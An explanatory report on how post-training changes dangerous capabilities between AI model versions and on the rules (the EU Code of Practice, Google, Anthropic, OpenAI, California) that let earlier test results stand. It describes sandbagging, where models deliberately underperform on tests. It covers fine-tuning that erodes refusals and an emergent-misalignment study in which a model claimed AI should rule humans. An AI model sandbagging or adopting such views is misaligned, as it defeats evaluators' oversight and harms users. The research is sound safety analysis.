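# How fine-tuning, distillation and better elicitation change dangerous capabilities between versions of an AI model

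## Model versions, post-training and what a capability test measures

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. After testing, developers keep adjusting the models, customers adapt them to their own uses, and some are available as files that anyone can download and alter. Repeating every test after each change would be slow and expensive, so developers and regulators often use one version's results for a later version, a practice called carry-over.

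Applying one version's capability test results to another is sound if the changes between the two versions leave the model's dangerous capabilities roughly unchanged. Most such changes cost little compared with the training that produced the model, but they may still have a large effect.

### From base model to finished system

These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train a network by giving it examples and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its outputs. A model version is one set of weights, together with the system built around it, that someone releases or tests under its own name or date.

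Developers start with pre-training, the largest training run, in which they train the network on an enormous body of text, often with images and sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result of this expensive run, before any tuning, is called the base model. It has learned a great deal, but it tends to continue whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with another question.

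Post-training is all the training that happens after the base model exists. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes behavior that earned a reward more likely. The reward might be for a human rater's approval or a correct answer to a math problem. Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

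Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation spreads the teacher's abilities to other models, even when the teacher's owner keeps the weights secret. It cannot by itself make the best models more capable, because it needs a teacher that already exists.

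The developer then builds a system around the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other parts. One important part is the scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent and work through a long task. Another is the filter, which blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Filters and trained refusals are both safeguards, meaning anything meant to keep a capability from being used for harm. Somebody who downloads the weights also gets the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but not the filters, which run on the developer's servers.

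### Who can change a model, and at what cost

The developer can change any part of a model, and commonly updates a released one by fine-tuning it further instead of repeating pre-training. A customer with fine-tuning access supplies examples, the developer's service does the training, and the customer can then use the altered model without holding its weights. The developer can inspect what passes through its service, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by scientists and officials from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Building a new scaffold requires only the ability to send the model requests, not access to its weights.

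In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving finished models and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cited an estimate of about $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, and those shares of it would be $500,000 and $5,000. But teaching a small model from a larger one's explanations cost about 2.5% as much as the original training, and fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text about 10%. Prompting and scaffolding needed no training, though some of these methods made each answer cost a hundred times as much.

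Recent models fit this pattern less closely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) used in each stage of building Olmo 3, an open family of models in two sizes. Each size has an "Instruct" variant, which answers directly, and a "Think" variant, which writes out long reasoning first. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives comparable figures for another language model.

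| Model | Base model (GPU-hours) | Later training | GPU-hours | Share of base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 246,513 | Instruct | 4,169 | 1.7% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 246,513 | Think | 10,046 | 4.1% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1,120,912 | Instruct | 7,128 | 0.6% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1,120,912 | Think | 96,561 | 8.6% | Morrison and colleagues |
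| EngGPT2 | about 235,000 | All post-training | about 4,000 | 1.7% | *EngGPT2* |

EngGPT2's post-training cost about €8,000 at the €2 per GPU-hour its developers assumed. The Olmo percentages are slightly low because the shared "base" already includes one round of fine-tuning, and they also exclude experiments. Trial runs, failures and comparisons took 82% of all the GPU-hours spent on Olmo 3, and more than 91% of those at every post-training stage. Someone who copies a published recipe can skip these experiments, and so needs far less compute than the developers who found it.

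Reinforcement learning is why the Think variants take so much compute to train, since the model must generate many long attempts to learn from. Its share of training compute may grow. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. It is unknown whether that trend holds for models a thousand times larger, but post-training won't necessarily take as little compute in future models as it did in many past ones.

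### What a test score mixes together

A capability is something a model can do, at some level of competence and under some conditions. A propensity is what the model tends to do when it can do several things. Elicitation is drawing out a model's full ability during a test, for instance by finding the right instructions, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. A test score depends on all three, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the capability, that it tends not to use it, or that the elicitation was inadequate.

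Suppose three models each get five of fifty long multiplications right, a score of 10%, but for different reasons. The first never learned to multiply large numbers. The second can multiply well, but its developer tuned it as a homework tutor, so it usually gives a hint and leaves the pupil to finish. The third can also multiply and tries to answer, but it has to do so immediately, without written working, and almost no person or model can multiply seven-digit numbers that way.

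Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of plain answers would probably stop the second model from giving hints. The third would succeed without any training if it were allowed to show its working. The first would have to learn how to multiply. If the task were dangerous, the three models would pose very different risks despite their identical scores, because two of them need only one small change to succeed.

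In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One of them, while preparing a cybersecurity study, had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an unannounced update. A researcher who counted only completed tasks could have mistaken the refusals for a loss of skill.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A harder problem is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, which would make a propensity look like an incapacity. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, discuss fine-tuning as a way to reveal the hidden ability, but observe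 that it works only where people can supply examples of good performance, which they can't do for skills that no human has.

Capability and elicitation are hard to separate. If evaluators fine-tune a model on a hundred examples and its score rises sharply, they may have taught it a new ability or brought out one it already had. For judging risk, this distinction often matters less than the resources the fine-tuning required, since anyone else with the same access could do it too.

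### Why a failed test gives only a lower limit

In a capability test, *s* is the score a model got and *c* is the score the same weights would reach with the best possible elicitation. The difference, *c* − *s*, is the elicitation gap. Leaving lucky guesses aside, *s* can't be higher than *c*, so a high *s* proves that *c* is high. The test doesn't measure the gap, so a low *s* is compatible with almost any *c*.

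Barnett and Thiergart argue that any method that judges ability from observed behaviour can, in principle, establish only a lower limit on that ability. There is no accepted way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do, and later scaffolding or fine-tuning may let it succeed at tasks it previously failed. In one case they cite, new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a set of software-vulnerability tasks from 5% to 71%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about harmful behaviour generally: the worst that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst that could happen.

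The lower limit applies only to the tested task under test conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will be useful elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that do well in controlled trials but worse in real work, partly because some had already seen the test questions in their training data. A benchmark can thus both understate what a model could do with more effort and overstate what a typical user will get from it.

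Failed tests are still useful. Judging the risk of misuse requires knowing how much of *c* a plausible attacker could extract, not *c* itself. If the evaluators have better tools than the attacker, such as a copy of the model without refusals and the freedom to fine-tune it, then their failure after a determined effort is evidence that the attacker would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current testing meets the standard, and they point out that the evaluators lose their advantage once the weights are public or stolen.

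Such evidence also becomes less reliable over time. A failed test shows what a particular set of weights did with the elicitation methods available at the time, and those methods improve even when the weights do not change. Applying the result to a new version therefore assumes that the training in between added little capability and that outsiders have not become much better at eliciting what the model can do.

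### Tests that need people

A computer can rerun an automated benchmark overnight. Tests with human participants take longer to repeat, but they answer questions that benchmarks leave open. In expert red-teaming, specialists search for ways to make a model produce harmful material. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that these exercises usually stop as soon as the material appears, so it is unclear whether anyone could act on it. They also object that the exercises rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine.

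Uplift studies measure how a model affects people's performance by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues express the outcome as a ratio, *U* = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI), where 1 means no effect. They recommend adding a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything.

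*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale of a serious trial. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, which came to nearly 24,000 scheduled hours of paid time. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and half had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This gives a *U* of about 0.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group did about 1.4 times as well, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

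This is useful evidence of a modest effect, but only for beginners using models from mid-2025. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so elicitation was a problem here too, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight weeks were over, and the paper appeared the following February.

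Most studies are smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median size of 110, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists biological studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that it is also hard to decide who counts as a novice, pay participants enough that they try hard, and keep AI away from a comparison group whose ordinary search engines now include it.

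A trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run", as one interviewee put it. Each repetition needs new recruits. Even then, model versions are hard to compare because people become more practised with AI between trials, so a higher score in the second trial may reflect users' greater skill as much as improvements in the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues write that models now advance "week to week" while large human studies take months. They propose forecasting a minor new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials, and reserving human studies for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a set threshold. However, few trials are available to fit the regression. Their table of public evaluations has nine entries, four with no sample size, and a regression built on so few cases could easily miss a kind of change that none of them contained.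 Developers' formal carry-over rules work in much the same way, using a less demanding check to decide whether the more demanding tests must be run again.

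## Rules that let one version's test results stand for the next

The most detailed carry-over rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the market. Companies can sign the voluntary Code as a way of meeting those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers severe risks. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the experts who led the Code's drafting had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

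The Code's final text dates from 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, will review the Code at least every two years, according to a summary by another law firm, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories were still discussing how to implement some of the Code's measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

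### The assessment that carry-over shortens

Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the analysis. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers.

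The analysis includes capability tests, and the Code sets a demanding standard for elicitation in them. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model's abilities and to guard against deliberate underperformance. The Code's examples are fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and changes to test-time compute, the computation a model may spend on one task. At a minimum, testers must elicit as much from the model as a relevant attacker could, and reproduce the tools and scaffolds that ordinary deployments are likely to use. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

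A company must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original justification no longer holds. The Code lists further post-training, new tools and more computation per task as possible grounds. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

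The Code therefore doesn't assume that changes that take few resources are harmless. It lets a company reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", and its Appendix 2 eases the requirements further for a model that closely resembles one already judged safe. For most purposes, the Code counts versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model, but in an Appendix 2 comparison "model" means a single version.

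### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

Under Appendix 2, a company first picks a "safe reference model". The reference must meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or it was on the market before the Code's publication.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
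3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Under the first condition, an older model can serve as a reference even if it never had the full assessment. The appendix sets no limit on how long it can do so.

The company then compares the new model with the reference, one systemic risk at a time. A new version might qualify for chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. To count as "similarly safe or safer", it must also meet three conditions:

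1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On light-weight benchmarks, cheap automated tests of general ability and of the specific dangerous capability, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to suspect such a rise.

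The benchmarks must be at least state-of-the-art, and the company has to run them under the same provision that governs its main capability tests. That provision refers to the elicitation duties, so a quick run with a plain prompt probably wouldn't be enough. The Code also provides for "lighter-touch" checks throughout a model's life, which it explicitly exempts from those duties.

When comparing the models, the company must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin, and its size matters a great deal on a small benchmark. Suppose a reference model answers 40% of 200 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.9 points. Two equally capable models could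 score nearly 10 points apart by chance if each were tested on its own random set of questions. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the noise but not remove it.

If the old model scored 40% on a benchmark and the new one scored 45%, one company might attribute the difference to chance and declare the models similar. Another might test further because the data can't rule out a real gain of ten points or more. A safety margin has to follow the second approach and treat uncertainty as a reason against reusing the old model's results. Otherwise, a company could qualify to reuse them more easily by choosing a smaller, noisier benchmark.

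The appendix also leaves unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

### What the status changes

A model that qualifies gets relief from four main duties.

| Duty under the Code | For most models | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
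| Testing by independent evaluators before release | Required, unless the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
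| Public summary of the model's safety report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

A company whose models all qualify need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either. It must still send the AI Office a report on each model and explain how the model and its reference model meet the conditions. Appendix 2 does not expressly excuse the company from doing its own testing, although the general rule against duplication lets it reuse earlier work.

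The exemption therefore mostly reduces outside scrutiny. Once the company decides that two versions are alike, it no longer has to use independent evaluators, who might have found a difference. The AI Office can still challenge the company's reasoning, but it would rely mainly on the company's own evidence.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are not acceptable. The company then has six months either to find another suitable reference or to complete everything it skipped for the models that relied on the old one. The clause doesn't require the company to withdraw those models in the meantime, though its general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies.

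### Google's two-part test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its newer "Tracked Capability Levels" cover weaker abilities that could pose significant risks. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

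A later version of a Google model needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. For instance, a version could become much better at translation and need no new full assessment.

Google looks for such increases when it completes a round of post-training. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. To decide whether an increase matters for safety, it may also run lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Because these tests are optional and general benchmarks are the first filter, a version whose fine-tuning had improved one hazardous skill and little else might never undergo them.

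Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Small gains between full assessments therefore add up in the comparison, which prevents the gradual drift that the EU appendix leaves possible. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment.

Unlike the EU conditions, the two-part test covers only capability. A version that was more likely to comply with harmful requests, but no more capable of carrying them out, would not meet the first part. Google assesses safeguards under a separate procedure for models that have reached one of its levels.

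### Anthropic's trigger and its replacement

Anthropic once used numerical thresholds to decide when to carry out a comprehensive assessment. From October 2024, it did so after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both produces a fourfold rise.

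The six-month limit covered improvements that used too little computation to count towards the fourfold rise. Researchers can express these as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training computation that would have had the same effect, but Anthropic counted months instead. This was crude, since a month of post-training might change a model greatly or hardly at all, but it meant that nobody had to notice a rise in capability before testing for one.

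The interval was previously three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its log of policy updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It extended the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the same review, Anthropic found that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that these tests had greatly underestimated its models.

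Anthropic had previously specified that elicitation should use 1% of a model's compute, and that tests should leave a sixfold buffer in scale before a model reached a dangerous level. The October 2024 policy also replaced these two numbers with general requirements to match the effort of potential attackers and to estimate informally how further development would affect results. Anthropic explained that the science of testing could not yet support confident predictions about the right buffer.

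In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the numerical trigger with regular reporting. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report includes capability and alignment tests for each model, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping.

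Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis between reports if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

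Anthropic still has a schedule, but it now sets the dates of Risk Reports covering all the company's models. Between reports, the analysis of any one version depends on Anthropic's judgement of how much it has improved. A version released just after one report's cut-off date could go about seven months before it appears in the next. Anthropic also publishes system cards, safety documents that accompany new models, but it aims to make Risk Reports more thorough.

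### OpenAI's default for derived models

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies whenever a new release or an update could plausibly cross one of its capability thresholds and OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover the resulting risks. The lower of its two thresholds, "High", marks capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, such as the ability to give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon.

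OpenAI's framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update or a distilled model only if that model shows an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. It also applies when a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model makes the earlier safety reports unsuitable, for example when OpenAI gives customers fine-tuning access or publishes the weights. OpenAI thus recognises that the same weights can become more dangerous when other people can change them. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

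The most direct version of the carry-over rule is in a footnote. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Quantising means storing the weights with less numerical precision so that the model costs less to run.

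This default is easier to defend for quantising, which teaches a model nothing new, and for distillation from a single teacher, because the student will usually be weaker than the teacher. It is harder to defend for fine-tuning, which can use material that the original model never saw, so the original's abilities do not limit the new version's in the same way. The exception for unexpected increases helps only if somebody runs a test that could reveal one.

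Models covered by the framework undergo "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests with preset warning levels. If the results stay below those levels, the advisory group may decide that no further work is needed. It can also order "Deep Dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outside organisations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties and cites the EU's Appendix 2. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the model's "capabilities have not materially changed".

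The last of these is looser than the Code's exception, which requires that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and resources available to it) have not changed. OpenAI's wording omits propensities and affordances, and adds "materially". This is a public summary, and OpenAI's full EU framework may be stricter, but the summary alone suggests fewer updates than the Code requires. OpenAI also writes that it "may" run lighter checks when it releases an updated model, while the Code commits signatories to running them at suitable points throughout a model's life.

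### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

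California's law sets no numerical test for a substantial modification. It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but leaves most of the content of those rules to them. Google uses its two-part test to determine "whether a substantial modification has been made". OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its California framework, does not define the term, and its detailed conditions for updating a report apply only to models subject to the EU Act.

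### The case for carrying results forward

The main argument for these rules is proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match risk. The European Commission bases the Code on this principle and adds that companies need not duplicate assessments that remain appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the policy was rewritten, called for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Google describes proportionality as a way of "balancing safety with innovation". If a company changes only a chatbot's tone, a new trial with human participants would take months and probably find nothing.

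Too much retesting can also make each test worse. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval, because meeting the deadline left less time to improve elicitation. A company with a fixed number of testers may learn more from one careful study of a substantially new model than from four hurried studies of nearly identical versions.

Qualified testers are also scarce, so having them repeat old tests leaves fewer available for new ones. Under the Code, they should have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or a similar qualification, as well as knowledge of both AI testing and the hazard. The Code provides for a shortage by allowing a company to go without outside evaluators if a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

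OpenAI argues that it can release better models more often because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training", so it needs automated tests that keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. But if less training can now produce new capabilities, a small amount of training is poorer evidence that a version has stayed the same, which weakens the case for reusing the previous version's test results.

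### Four premises

Rules that carry test results over to a new version depend on four premises, though each rule relies on some more than others. The first is that versions with similar scores on lightweight benchmarks have similar dangerous capabilities. The EU comparison makes this an explicit condition, and Google and OpenAI also use automated tests to decide whether a model needs closer study. The premise could fail if the benchmark consists of short factual questions but the danger lies in carrying out a long task with tools. It could also fail if both versions already answer almost every question correctly, because the scores then can't show further improvement.

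These rules also assume, to varying degrees, that a small amount of extra training changes a model's capabilities only slightly. OpenAI's default for derived models relies on this assumption most openly. Anthropic's fourfold-compute rule relied on it too, though the six-month limit gave some protection if the assumption was wrong. The EU Code relies on it least, since it lists further post-training as a possible reason for a new assessment.

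Carrying test results over also depends on safeguards surviving modification. This matters most for capable models, which a company may have judged acceptable despite dangerous abilities because their safeguards worked. The Code requires companies to test safeguards against deliberate fine-tuning attacks in a full assessment, but its comparison between versions covers only *known* differences. A company that fine-tuned a model for customer service and did not retest its refusals might not know of any. OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few safeguards beyond those already in place.

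Finally, the first test must have come close to the model's full ability. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be two versions' scores on a dangerous task, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ their elicitation gaps, the amounts by which those scores fall short of full ability. Their full abilities differ by (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*g*₂ − *g*₁), but comparing scores measures only the first part. Suppose a score of 60 would be dangerous and both versions score 40. If the gaps are 5 and 25, the first version's full ability is 45 and the second's is 65, so anyone relying on the earlier result would wrongly conclude that the later version is below the dangerous level.

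If both gaps are 25, the two versions really are alike, but both are dangerous and the original approval was a mistake. Repeating the same weak test on each new version would give a score of 40 every time. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on ability, and the EU requires companies to include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they judge whether risks are acceptable. Neither specifies the size of the margin, which depends on how far fine-tuning, better tools and more computation can raise a model's score.

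## Changes from ordinary fine-tuning and point releases

Most changes to a released model aren't intended to weaken its safeguards or teach it hazardous skills. A bank might teach a chatbot its own terminology, a school might tune one to explain fractions, or a developer might issue a point release, an update that adds a decimal to the version number, to make answers friendlier or code more reliable. If earlier test results can safely be applied to any changed model, they should apply to these.

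Evaluation results from one version of a model carry over to the next less well than one might expect, given the modest purpose of ordinary fine-tuning and point releases. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary data has made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and training on one narrow bad habit has changed how models behave on unrelated subjects. Those experiments mostly measure propensity, or how a model tends to behave, rather than capability. Real releases also make models more capable, though companies seldom disclose which part of the training produced the gains. Some fine-tuning and point releases have made models safer.

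### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses, on average, than before. Deliberately harmful data did more damage, but the harmless data did enough for Qi and colleagues to conclude that a customer's fine-tuning might undo even impeccable safety training.

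These models are now old, and the size of the effect was hard to estimate because most researchers trained each model only once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training to see how much the result varied. They used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion weights) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (about 7 billion). They trained each on two public sets of 14,624 general questions and answers, neither of which included questions about safety.

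Fraser and colleagues trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave them 100 versions, and a further experiment with the smaller model added 50 more. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, ranging from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. Another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

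Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase varied even between runs with the same starting weights, data and settings. After four passes through one dataset, the smaller model scored 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another, which means it fulfilled about 321 of the 440 requests in one run and about 361 in the other.

The choice of questions can't explain that gap, because every version got the same 440. Chance may explain some of it. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and when Fraser and colleagues put the questions to a single version five times, its score varied. Scores varied more for fine-tuned versions than for the originals. One version refused to write abuse about a group of students on one attempt and wrote it on another.

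A single run of a refusal test is therefore weak evidence that two versions are alike. If a company tests its customised model once and it scores two or three points above the original, the true difference could be zero or several times the measured one. Repeating the questions reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the answers, but not from randomness in training, so a company that tests one fine-tuned model and releases a second copy, retrained from scratch on the same data, has not tested the model it released.

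Harmless data might have this effect because the mechanics of fine-tuning disturb the weights that encode refusals, whatever the data contains. To test this, Fraser and colleagues had the smaller model answer all the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. The questions, the method and the number of examples stayed the same, but the content was no longer new to the model. Harmfulness rose only slightly by the end of training, and on one dataset it fell after the first pass. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content or a new style of answering, which is what customers want from fine-tuning.

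Training on a narrow subject can also compromise a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2024), who found this effect after training on school mathematics problems, and Li and colleagues (2025), who concluded that training on long written reasoning could raise the risks further. Reasoning is one of the main abilities developers now try to improve after pre-training.

None of this shows that a model became more capable of doing harm. Fraser and colleagues distinguished compliance from harm by measuring how offensive the answers to the hate-speech requests were. The larger model's answers became more offensive after fine-tuning. The smaller model's answers changed much less, even though it complied more often. When asked for insults, it sometimes produced a harmless remark about the economy, which the benchmark counted as a fulfilled request.

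A loss of refusals does not invalidate a capability result that evaluators obtained with refusals already removed, but it undermines any judgement that relied on the model refusing.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets through OpenAI's own service, and its harmfulness score fell, although the same data had made two other models less safe. A run cost $17.42 on one dataset and $37.95 on the other. The difference in results is probably due to what OpenAI did around the training. The service's log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI added its own protections during training or when the model answered.

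The experiment tested only small models on English requests, and scored them with one benchmark and one automated judge. Larger models may keep refusing more reliably after fine-tuning, and developers have had time to make refusals more durable. The experiment is evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards and that a single measurement is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of how much a current leading model would change.

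### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, but it can also make the model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans and advice that could hurt the person asking. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

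The wider change in behaviour did not appear when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the model still learned to write the same flawed code. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is careless or malicious, and the model appears to have learned something closer to that character than to a rule about code.

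Refusal tests could easily miss such a change. The altered model still declined far more harmful requests than models that researchers had trained to comply with everything, so it would have looked fairly safe on a benchmark of only such requests, even though it gave bad advice to people who asked innocent questions. A lightweight comparison between versions needs to include ordinary conversations as well as dangerous ones, because a model's behavior in one can change while its behavior in the other stays the same.

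Later work found the effect in other models and with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Honesty fell less, from 56.3% to 46.2% on a separate test. With 70 billion weights, the model is 10 times the size of the larger of the two that Fraser and colleagues trained, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

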